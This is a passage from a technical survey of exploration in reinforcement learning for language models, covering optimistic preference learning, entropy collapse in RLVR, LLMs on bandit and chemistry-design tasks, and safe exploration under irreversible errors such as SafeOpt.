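Their example has two possible responses, and the original model almost never gives the better one. Online DPO can stay well short of the best result for up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, and the probability of this does not shrink as the problem gets harder. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The formula gives about 260 rounds for $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$.

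Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, the $\tilde y_i$ are responses generated by the original model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. Lowering the loss makes these responses less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses. Xie and colleagues show that this is a form of optimism, like the bonus in UCB1. They prove that the number of comparisons needed no longer grows exponentially with $1/\beta$ if the class of models includes the best one and does not spread over too many different responses.

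The guarantee is still loose because it contains a factor of $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards. For $R = 5$, this factor is about 485 million. A response whose reward is 5 points higher than another's wins 99.3% of comparisons between them, so we learn very little from most of those judgements.

In a small test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, XPO won 29.4% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3% without the extra term. Xie and colleagues warn that repeated training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so this test does not establish an advantage.

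*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimistic methods can also compare the wrong pairs. Its first example concerns VPO, a relative of XPO that draws both responses in a pair from its current model. There are three possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. VPO measures each response against a baseline that usually gives the one with a reward of 1.

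Suppose VPO happens to compare the two poor responses first. It still has no data on how either compares with the good one, so its estimates for both are optimistic and it keeps sampling them. But it then compares them with each other, which gives no information about the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for $\tfrac12 e^{R/\beta}$ rounds, or about 11,000 if $R/\beta = 10$.

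XPO avoids this trap by taking one response from the original model. But if the original model nearly always gives a terrible response, two much better ones will both beat it almost every time, so those comparisons do not show which of the two is better. Similarly, two chess masters' games against a beginner do not show who is stronger. This objection is weaker, because Li and Yan prove a shortfall of only 0.01 here, with a probability of at least 1/64.

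Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current model with one from the previous version, which improves as training goes on. The regret after $T$ rounds is of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$. For $\beta = 0.02$ and 10,000 rounds, ignoring other factors, this is about 105, compared with 100 for $\sqrt{T}$. The bound has no factor that grows exponentially with the reward range, although Xie and colleagues had called such a factor intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. But the bound covers only a fixed list of responses with no prompts, and Li and Yan did not test the method on a language model.

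### Which pairs help most

Cercola and colleagues estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. After training a reward model, they measure how sharply its loss curves around the fitted weights of its last layer. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, other weights would fit the data almost as well, so the weights are uncertain in that direction. Their method draws weights from the resulting distribution, picks the response that scores best under them, and pairs it with another response that is either strong or hard to compare with the first.

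Cercola and colleagues tested this on a very small language model with 70 million parameters, again with a model as the judge. With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of choices correctly, against 56.1% when the pairs were random. Guessing would get 50%. With 3,500 comparisons, it predicted 63.5% correctly, against 54.9% for random pairs, but these results came from a single run. In this larger test, choosing strong rivals worked best, and choosing rivals purely for uncertainty gave only 58.7%. They did not measure whether the language model's answers improved.

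A pair that teaches the reward model a lot may be a poor example for the language model. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared ways to choose pairs from the responses of 30 language models, with another language model as judge. They used the resulting choices to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement in benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

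| Pairs chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| For the greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| By double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| For a large predicted gap in quality (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| For the largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty produced a worse language model than choosing them at random. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the difference was just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues consider significant. The two methods that select pairs with a large gap between the answers produced better language models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. Pairs with a clear winner and a clear loser give DPO a cleaner signal than pairs of similar answers.

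These results are compatible with those from Google DeepMind. Asghari and colleagues' method sends the most uncertain pair to the judge, but the language model also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses. The reward model can thus learn from uncertain pairs while the language model gets clear examples. A developer who uses DPO without a reward model needs the same pair to serve both purposes.

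### Uncertain scores and uncertain values

The spread of an ensemble shows how much its members disagree about what a judge will choose, which can be very different from uncertainty about what people value. Suppose judges choose the shorter of two answers 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then scores short answers $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points higher, whether everyone slightly prefers short answers or 60% of people always want short answers and the rest always want long ones.

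With enough data, the ensemble members all predict 0.41 in both cases, and the method stops requesting judgements. In the second case, the language model should determine which kind of user it is talking to. Collecting several people's judgements on the same pair would distinguish the two cases. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses such data to train reward models that predict a spread as well as an average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also separates disagreement among annotators from disagreement within an ensemble.

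A bias that all judges share is harder to detect. If they consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, every ensemble member learns the same preference, and the ensemble's uncertainty falls as the data accumulate. Active selection then helps the reward model learn the bias from fewer labels.

Random mistakes do less harm than consistent bias, because more data can average them out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes models that multiply the difference between two responses' scores by a number $\beta_j$ for each judge $j$. If one response leads by 1 point, a careful judge with $\beta_j = 2$ picks it 88% of the time, and a careless one with $\beta_j = 0.2$ only 55%. One choice by the careful judge provides about as much statistical information about the lead as 42 by the careless one. The survey therefore treats choosing the judge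 and choosing the pair of responses as parts of the same problem. But a judge with a consistent bias can also have a high $\beta_j$, so a high $\beta_j$ alone is a poor reason to trust a judge.

Tests with human labels are less encouraging than the simulations. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) studied simulated control tasks in which the judge compares two sequences of actions. With crowd-sourced human choices, none of the active methods beat the same method using randomly selected comparisons. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) found that selection by BALD collapsed on texts labelled for emotion, where annotators often disagree, while random selection remained stable. In theory, BALD should avoid wasting labels on noise from such disagreement.

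Neither test involved RLHF on a large language model, so they do not refute the tenfold gain, but they give developers a reason to pick some pairs at random and have several people judge each one. Developers could use those pairs to see whether active selection is working and where people disagree. They would need another check, such as testing whether the answers are correct, to find a bias that all the judges share.

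## How well language models explore

For many tasks, a program can check the result, so no human judge is needed. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a language model answers a maths or coding problem and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 popularized this way of improving a model's reasoning.

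A common algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples several responses to each problem and gives each an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

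The model explores here only through random sampling. If it finds a particular solution once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of eight responses contains it is 0.8%.

### Entropy collapse

The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities measures this randomness. During RLVR it often falls steeply to a very low level, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. The model's responses to the same problem then vary little. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less well the further its entropy collapses.

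Ganqu Cui and colleagues studied the collapse in 2025 on eleven models from four families. According to a blog summary, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the run. The models made 76% of their total improvement in the same period. The researchers fitted a formula to this relationship, which verl's *Recipe* (2025), the project page for their code, gives as

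$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

Here $R$ is the model's score, $H$ is its entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. When $H$ is small, $e^H$ is close to $1+H$, so the score rises almost in proportion to the entropy lost. The formula also implies a maximum score, because entropy cannot fall below zero. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.9$, a model that starts with an entropy of 0.3 scores 0.36 and cannot exceed 0.50 however long it trains.

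Cui and colleagues also derived why entropy falls. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) gives their result for one training step as

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi, A),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi$ the probability of a token and $A$ its advantage. Suppose a model chooses between two next steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the likely step leads to right answers and training raises its probability to 0.95, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. If the unlikely step is the right one and training raises it to 0.2, the entropy rises to 0.72 bits. A fairly good model is usually right where it is confident, so the first case is more common and entropy keeps falling. In a short test on a small model, *Taming Extreme Tokens* found that a few tokens with extreme values dominated the covariance.

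The formula describes a correlation, so lost entropy may not be what stops the improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that other researchers deliberately reduced entropy and saw performance improve. A bandit learner that has correctly identified the best arm also has low entropy, so whether the collapse does harm depends on which options the model has stopped trying.

### Whether training widens or only sharpens a model's abilities

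In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ responses is right. Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

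In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

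To check whether the base models' success came from lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one maths dataset. The base model reasoned validly at least once on 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. In programming, a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

The base model also gave high probability to the responses that the trained model wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones. *Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's responses, did raise pass@k well above the base model's.

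Entropy collapse explained only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

The conclusion is narrow because what counts as a new ability depends on the choice of $k$. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would solve any problem with enough attempts. A user would rarely see a solution that a model finds once in 256 attempts. The experiments also covered only open models from early 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, and left open whether models trained for much longer would overtake the base model, so they don't establish a limit for the leading models of late 2026.

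*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which sets the order of training problems, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. This is plausible because GRPO gets no signal from a problem when all the model's sampled attempts fail. Skills learned on easier problems could raise the model's chance of solving a harder one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and GRPO could then raise it further.

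### Why a plain entropy bonus often fails

One possible remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward, as is standard in reinforcement learning. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRE* that in a language model, this bonus moves probability to useless tokens as well as plausible ones. The model chooses among some 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which make no sense at any given point, whereas an Atari game has about ten actions, and a random one rarely ruins the game.

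The damage adds up over a long response. If the bonus moves a total probability of $\epsilon$ to unusable tokens at each step, the chance that a response of $T$ tokens avoids them all is $(1-\epsilon)^T$. For $\epsilon = 0.0001$, that chance is 95% at 512 tokens but only 44% at 8,192. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, it is 60% at 512 tokens and 0.03% at 8,192. Epsilon-greedy fails on a long combination lock for the same reason.

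This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because a model can sometimes recover from an odd token. But the experiments show the same dependence on length. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a weak bonus improved maths results when responses were limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 4,096, it lowered accuracy at every strength tested. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the strongest bonus lowered accuracy by 64 points, to about zero. Even a well-chosen bonus did worse than none in four of six comparisons across two model sizes and three tasks.

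Huang and colleagues' remedy is to reward entropy only within the smallest set of tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested, this raised Countdown accuracy from 72.4% to 75.3% and maths accuracy from 73.5% to 74.3%. On the smaller model, the gains were 2.8 and 1.2 points.

Cui and colleagues instead restrain training on the few tokens that reduce entropy most. One version, KL-Cov, penalizes large changes to the probabilities of tokens with high covariance. verl reports that KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2 and kept entropy more than ten times as high as it was without the method. In Huang and colleagues' tests on smaller models, KL-Cov improved accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

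A related version, Clip-Cov, limits updates for such tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a November account of lessons from training runs, recommends it over a general bonus but finds that it only slows the collapse. In runs without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy rose and fell with no clear trend. High entropy alone is therefore a poor goal, because it measures how widely the model spreads its choices, including choices it has no reason to try.

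### Language models playing bandits

A trained model may also have to explore while in use, when it learns only from what is in its prompt.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model on two arms, which were other agents to which the model could delegate arithmetic questions. The agents had success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the same as the two drugs, and before each choice the model saw how often each had succeeded. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, the models usually settled on one agent within a few rounds, often the worse one, and kept choosing it. UCB chose the better agent more often while still trying the other.

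Settling on one agent early loses few points in a game this short. Always choosing the worse agent loses only 5 points over 50 rounds, and even after 25 trials of each agent, the worse one would look better about a quarter of the time. But over a long game the loss would keep growing, as it did for the greedy learner.

In a second test, ten agents held different documents and had to decide whom to consult. They were told to balance exploration and exploitation, but they did worse than if they had chosen at random. The test was hard because the useful documents moved to other agents with each question, so past success was a poor guide. Still, a form of UCB with access to the same information did much better. In a third test, GPT-5 consulted the same much weaker model in 294 of 297 interactions.

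Average results can hide such failures. A *suffix failure* at round $t$ means that the learner never again picks the best arm from round $t$ to the end of the game. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, used this measure to examine what training does to a model's exploration. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits in several ways, then had each version play 64 games of 300 rounds:

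| Player | Average reward | Rounds on the best arm | Suffix failures at round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on the arms' rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Trained on worked examples of UCB | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

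Training improved average performance but made permanent mistakes more common. Of the trained models, the one that chose the best arm most often also had the most suffix failures, in 6 of 64 games. UCB, with the small bonus used here, had them in three games, so the difference between the two could be chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the rise from zero before training.

The model rewarded for matching UCB usually wrote down a slightly different formula in its reasoning:

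$$\bar{x}_i + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_i+1)}{n_i}}.$$

UCB uses $\ln t$ where the model's formula uses $\ln(n_i+1)$, so UCB's bonus for an arm grows while that arm goes unplayed. With $C = 0.5$, UCB's bonus for an arm played once is 0.99 in round 50 and 1.19 in round 300. In the model's formula it stays at 0.42, so an arm with one bad result may never be played again. Chen and colleagues think the reward encouraged this, because late in a game UCB nearly always picks the arm with the best average, and a model can match most of UCB's choices by being greedy.

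Arumugam and Griffiths rely on an algorithm, posterior sampling, for exploration instead of instructing language models to explore. In their version, one model keeps a written summary of what is known and uncertain about the environment. A second draws one plausible environment from the summary, and a third acts as if that environment were real.

This agent had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling on a bandit with one arm that gives a reward 60% of the time and four that each give one 40% of the time. That result came from only 20 runs and required a high temperature for the second model. At a temperature of 1 or lower, the supposedly random draws tended to favour the arm that had given a reward most often so far, so the agent became greedy again.

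Posterior sampling had a clearer advantage on two puzzles: finding a three-digit code among 720 possibilities with feedback on each digit, and Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word. In both, the agent using it had lower regret than three other designs for language model agents. In Wordle, the best of those designs did not significantly beat posterior sampling on GPT-4o, even when running on the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

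The agent's weak point was planning when actions had random outcomes. The algorithm determines what is worth exploring, but the language model still has to plan how to reach it. On a version of RiverSwim with only three states, the agent failed with GPT-4o but matched ordinary posterior sampling with o1-mini, a reasoning model. It struggled again on a longer river.

### Planning experiments

A chemist with a budget for 50 experiments also has to choose between improving on known results and looking elsewhere. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, make this choice on seven datasets of proteins, chemical reactions, catalysts and other materials. In each of ten rounds, the model saw all results so far and proposed a batch of 3 to 10 experiments, and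 the researchers looked up the results in the dataset. The largest dataset had 159,129 protein variants, of which the model could test 100.

Language models beat the best of the published Bayesian optimisation methods they were compared with on two datasets and fell short on others, and no configuration clearly beat the statistical methods overall. Knowledge of chemistry helped on average. Giving models chemical descriptions instead of meaningless labels was worth about one batch of experiments, though the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.2 to 2.6 batches.

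To see how the models chose, Akke and colleagues used the same Gaussian process to rate every proposed experiment by its predicted value and uncertainty. Models that reasoned before answering chose experiments with less uncertainty than any statistical method that used predictions did, including a greedy one. The models' proposals also stayed close to experiments already in the prompt, often differing in only one or two components, and reasoning strengthened this tendency.

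The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. A second language model read the traces and scored how strongly each favoured exploring. For models without tools, this score did not correlate with how new or rare the chosen experiments were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. Explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of these measures. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models try to explore but cannot tell which experiments would be informative.

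To test whether the cause was that the models were relying too much on what they already knew about chemistry, Akke and colleagues tracked how each model's beliefs about the best ingredients changed. A rational learner cannot predict whether its next result will raise or lower its estimate, because if it expected a rise it would already have raised the estimate. The models' beliefs changed predictably, in a way that indicates they overreacted to new results. The largest swing came after the first batch, and the pattern was the same whether or not the prompt contained chemical information. The models therefore relied too much on the results in their context, which the researchers call *context-stickiness*.

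The researchers then removed the results from the prompt, so the model could use them only through a statistical tool that supplied predictions and uncertainty estimates. When models had both the tool and the results in the prompt, their choices had moved about halfway towards those of the methods that seek uncertainty. With the tool alone, they chose uncertain experiments about as often as Thompson sampling did, and their stated intention to explore matched their choices more closely.

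This is good evidence that the history caused the narrow choices, but it does not show that a model without the history would explore well unaided. The tool can rank candidates by rules such as UCB, which favour uncertain experiments, and such a model has little else to guide its choices. Akke and colleagues respond that the closer match with stated intentions suggests that the model's behaviour changed as well.

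Removing the history also did not clearly change the scores. With so few experiments, staying close to a good result can be the right strategy, and the improvement may depend on whether a dataset rewards wider search. Across seven datasets, the correlation was 0.6, but its confidence interval was −0.25 to 0.96. A laboratory could reasonably let a statistical method choose the experiments and use the language model for its chemical knowledge. There is less reason to expect that hiding the data alone would improve results.

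### Unfamiliar environments

The agent in a household or a game must also find out what it can do. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, placed models in three text-based worlds, a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game, and told them to explore for up to 100 steps without giving them a task. The researchers had listed checkpoints in each world, such as places, objects and things that the agent can use. *Coverage* is the share of these that the agent discovered. Each model's notes then went to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which attempted tasks in that world:

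| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in task success with its notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Task training, which rewarded only finished tasks, made both small models explore less. Qwen2.5-7B stopped exploring the household after 12 steps on average, down from 37 before training. Notes from shallow exploration also did more harm than good, probably because they filled the prompt with incomplete information. But Claude Opus 4.5 found nearly everything, so language models don't always explore narrowly.

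Ye and colleagues restored exploration in the small models by adding one exploration run to training for every five task runs. The exploration runs were rewarded for coverage. Qwen3-4B then completed 77.2% of tasks, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. Its success rose to 79.5% when it first explored without a task, while the model trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first. The new training also reduced the share of repeated actions in failed attempts from 63% to 25%. The method needs a list of checkpoints, so someone must already know the training environments well.

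*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests exploration in unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. At the launch in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

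Choi and colleagues call insufficient exploration a fundamental limitation of current language model agents. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are strong evidence against that as a general claim. It is still unclear whether the newest models would do well on bandits or in the chemistry experiments, because those tests require other skills. In a game, pressing a button usually shows at once what it does, so a model that reasons well can learn a rule from a few presses. A single result from a bandit arm shows very little, so the learner has to retry arms that looked bad. In the chemistry experiments, the model can test only a small fraction of the candidates, so it has to judge where its own predictions are unreliable.

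The models also differ in age. Akke and colleagues' paper is from September, but it tested models such as GPT-5.4, which came out in March, when frontier models still scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. It has no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's two scores are another reason for caution, because they differ by 30 points and only the setup changed. As with the chemistry history, the setup can matter as much as the model.

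In all these tests, a bad choice can at most lose the model some reward or waste a few steps, and the next game starts afresh. A high score therefore does not show that a model would avoid trying something it could not undo.

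## Exploring where some mistakes cannot be undone

An *irreversible error* is a mistake whose harm no later good behaviour can make up for. Crashing a car is an example, whereas an agent that presses the wrong button on the combination lock just goes back to the first step and tries again. Most exploration methods accept bad results now in return for better decisions later, but after an irreversible error the agent has no chance to benefit from what it learned.

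### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". It has four premises:

1. The agent has two actions and has tried neither.
2. One action leads to Heaven, where every round pays 1, and the other to Hell, where every round pays 0.
3. No later action leads out of either place.
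4. Nothing the agent can observe beforehand tells the two actions apart.

In an example that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, two worlds differ only in which action is the good one. The paper shows that any fixed choice has zero regret in one world and the maximum in the other, which is 10,000 over 10,000 rounds. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 5,000 in both worlds, and any other probability raises the expected regret in one of them.

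Avoiding the first two actions doesn't help either. If a third action safely gave a reward of 0.5 every round, always taking it would again mean a regret of 5,000. In every case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so no learner can guarantee low regret without a further assumption.

Real choices are rarely so symmetrical. A person at the top of a cliff doesn't need to test both directions because they already know something about cliffs, so premise 4 is false for them. A learner that starts with no such knowledge has to get it from somewhere other than its own trials.

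### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, for one kind of agent, the small risk of an unlucky, irreversible choice adds up to certainty over a long life. Such an agent is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every environment a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation. This is a weaker requirement than low regret because it ignores how well the agent did earlier.

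Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent has pressed a certain button five times, with bad results, and never presses it again. There is an environment that matches all its experience so far, but in which a sixth press would give the maximum reward forever. In that environment the agent keeps missing an enormous gain, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of presses and any course of action that a program could carry out. The agent must therefore never stop trying every such course of action in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. The proof assumes that the agent can't get near-maximal reward forever in the real environment, since an agent that had found a way to do so could stop exploring.

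If the agent keeps trying something that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. In the long run the agent is destroyed with probability 1, unless every means of destruction passes out of its reach. Cohen and his co-authors call an agent in that position "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer harm itself. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time, including a form of Thompson sampling.

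The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and few designers would ask for optimal behaviour in every environment a program could simulate. An agent can avoid the disaster by giving up that aim. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 assigns a probability of one half to the reward never changing. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected discounted average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it should explore. If a try at step 100 fails, another is worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent should stop exploring.

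Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring. This is the same incomplete learning that occurs in the bandit problem, where it looked like a defect when the worst outcome was a slightly lower reward. Stopping protects the agent only if its prior makes it stop before it takes the fatal action.

### How a definition of regret can hide the damage

Some published guarantees seem to cover environments with traps because of how they define regret. Suppose the agent chooses Hell and stays there for 10,000 rounds. Compared with an agent that chose Heaven at the start, its regret is 10,000. But some definitions compare the agent's action in each round with the best action *in the state the agent is in*. Every action in Hell has reward 0, so the agent adds no regret while it is there, and its total regret is at most 1, from the first choice.

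Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell is a success by that measure. Asymptotic optimality has the same flaw. Ordinary regret was similarly misleading in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because it ignored the opponent's reactions. To interpret a regret bound for a dangerous environment, a reader needs to know whether the comparison policy starts from the same state as the agent and then follows its own path, or is judged on the states the agent's errors led to.

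### When errors can be undone

Plaut and his co-authors sort the assumptions that restore real guarantees into three groups: errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or the agent can get outside help. Assuming recoverable errors removes premise 3 of Heaven or Hell, and assuming prior knowledge or outside help removes premise 4.

Most of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. UCRL2's bound, for example, requires a finite diameter, which means the agent can get back from any state. Other methods assume that someone resets the agent after each episode. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a more general condition, which is that an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a while and then switches to the best policy must lose less and less by doing so as time goes on. Under this condition, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than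 the number of rounds, given a suitable discount function.

With a constant discount factor, this condition is stricter than it sounds, because the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery from mistakes. Suppose recovery takes ten steps without reward, after which every step gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, those ten steps carry 65% of the total discounted weight, and the share is the same for a mistake made a million steps later.

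The assumption that every error is recoverable holds in a video game and in most simulations, but where it fails, it can fail completely. A method that relies on it gives an agent no reason to avoid an error that can't be undone. Cohen and colleagues contrast this assumption with the common one that noise follows a bell curve, which is often slightly wrong and does slight harm.

A learner could try to enforce the condition by taking only actions from which it can probably return. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) describe an earlier method of this kind for MDPs. They note that a suitable policy doesn't always exist and that the method isn't guaranteed to end up with a good one. They study the simpler case in which an action doesn't affect the next round, and assume some prior knowledge instead.

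### Expanding a safe region

The SafeOpt algorithm needs one setting known to be safe and a limit on how fast safety can change. Suppose an engineer is adjusting a machine, and a measured safety value must never fall below 0. The value is 1 at setting 0 and changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting. It therefore cannot fall below 0 at any setting within 0.5 of the starting point, so all of those settings are safe.

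The engineer can now test the edge of that region. If the reading at 0.5 is 0.8, the same rule certifies another $0.8/2 = 0.4$. The next tests in that direction might go like this:

| Setting | Safety value | Certified as safe up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (known) | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 1.05 | 0.1 | 1.10 |

The steps shrink as the value nears the limit. In general, a safe setting $x$ certifies a new setting $x'$ if

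$$\ell(x) - L\, d(x, x') \ge h,$$

where $L$ is the limit on the slope, $d$ the distance and $h$ the lowest acceptable value. Because real readings contain noise, SafeOpt uses a lower confidence bound $\ell(x)$ from a Gaussian process in place of the reading. If the reading of 0.8 could be too high by 0.2, it certifies only 0.3 more.

SafeOpt looks for the best setting while enlarging the region it has certified as safe. In the original version, one quantity measures both quality and safety, such as a patient's comfort during spinal cord stimulation. In each round, the algorithm considers the certified settings that might be the best or might enlarge the region, and tests the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every test is safe and the algorithm finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach.

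That may be far from the best overall. If the machine is unsafe between 1.1 and 1.5 but works very well at 2, SafeOpt cannot reach 2 by certifying one setting after another. Sui and colleagues accept this limit, since no algorithm with the same knowledge could certify settings beyond the gap. SafeOpt can also waste tests on its own side of the gap. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), it expands the safe region in every direction, even those already known to be poor, while a newer method expands only where the best setting might lie.

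### When the slope or the confidence bound is wrong

Suppose the safety value could really change by 4 per unit. It might then be −1 at setting 0.5, and the first test could wreck the machine. A cautious engineer might assume a slope of 10 instead, but the starting point would then certify settings only up to 0.1. The engineer can't measure the slope first either because, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out, those measurements would already have to be safe.

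Fiedler and his co-authors also found a problem in how people use SafeOpt. The proof uses an extremely cautious formula to set the width of the confidence interval. For a simple function, ten tests and a 5% risk of failure, the formula can require more than 200 standard deviations on each side, which would certify almost nothing as safe. Engineers therefore use two, three or four standard deviations. Fiedler and his co-authors know of no implementation that follows the theory, so the proof's guarantee doesn't cover any of the implementations they know of.

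In a test of this shortcut, SafeOpt ran 10,000 times on an artificial function, with confidence bounds set at two standard deviations and a correct limit on the slope. It broke the safety limit in 2,862 runs. The share would be different for another function, but the test shows that the shortcut can fail often even when the limit on the slope is correct.

Fiedler and colleagues offer two fixes. One uses newer confidence bounds that are narrow enough to be practical, but it needs a limit on the function's overall complexity, which is very hard to know. The other drops that requirement and relies for safety on a limit on the function's slope. The second seems better for a physical machine, because an engineer can often say how fast a temperature or a force could change.

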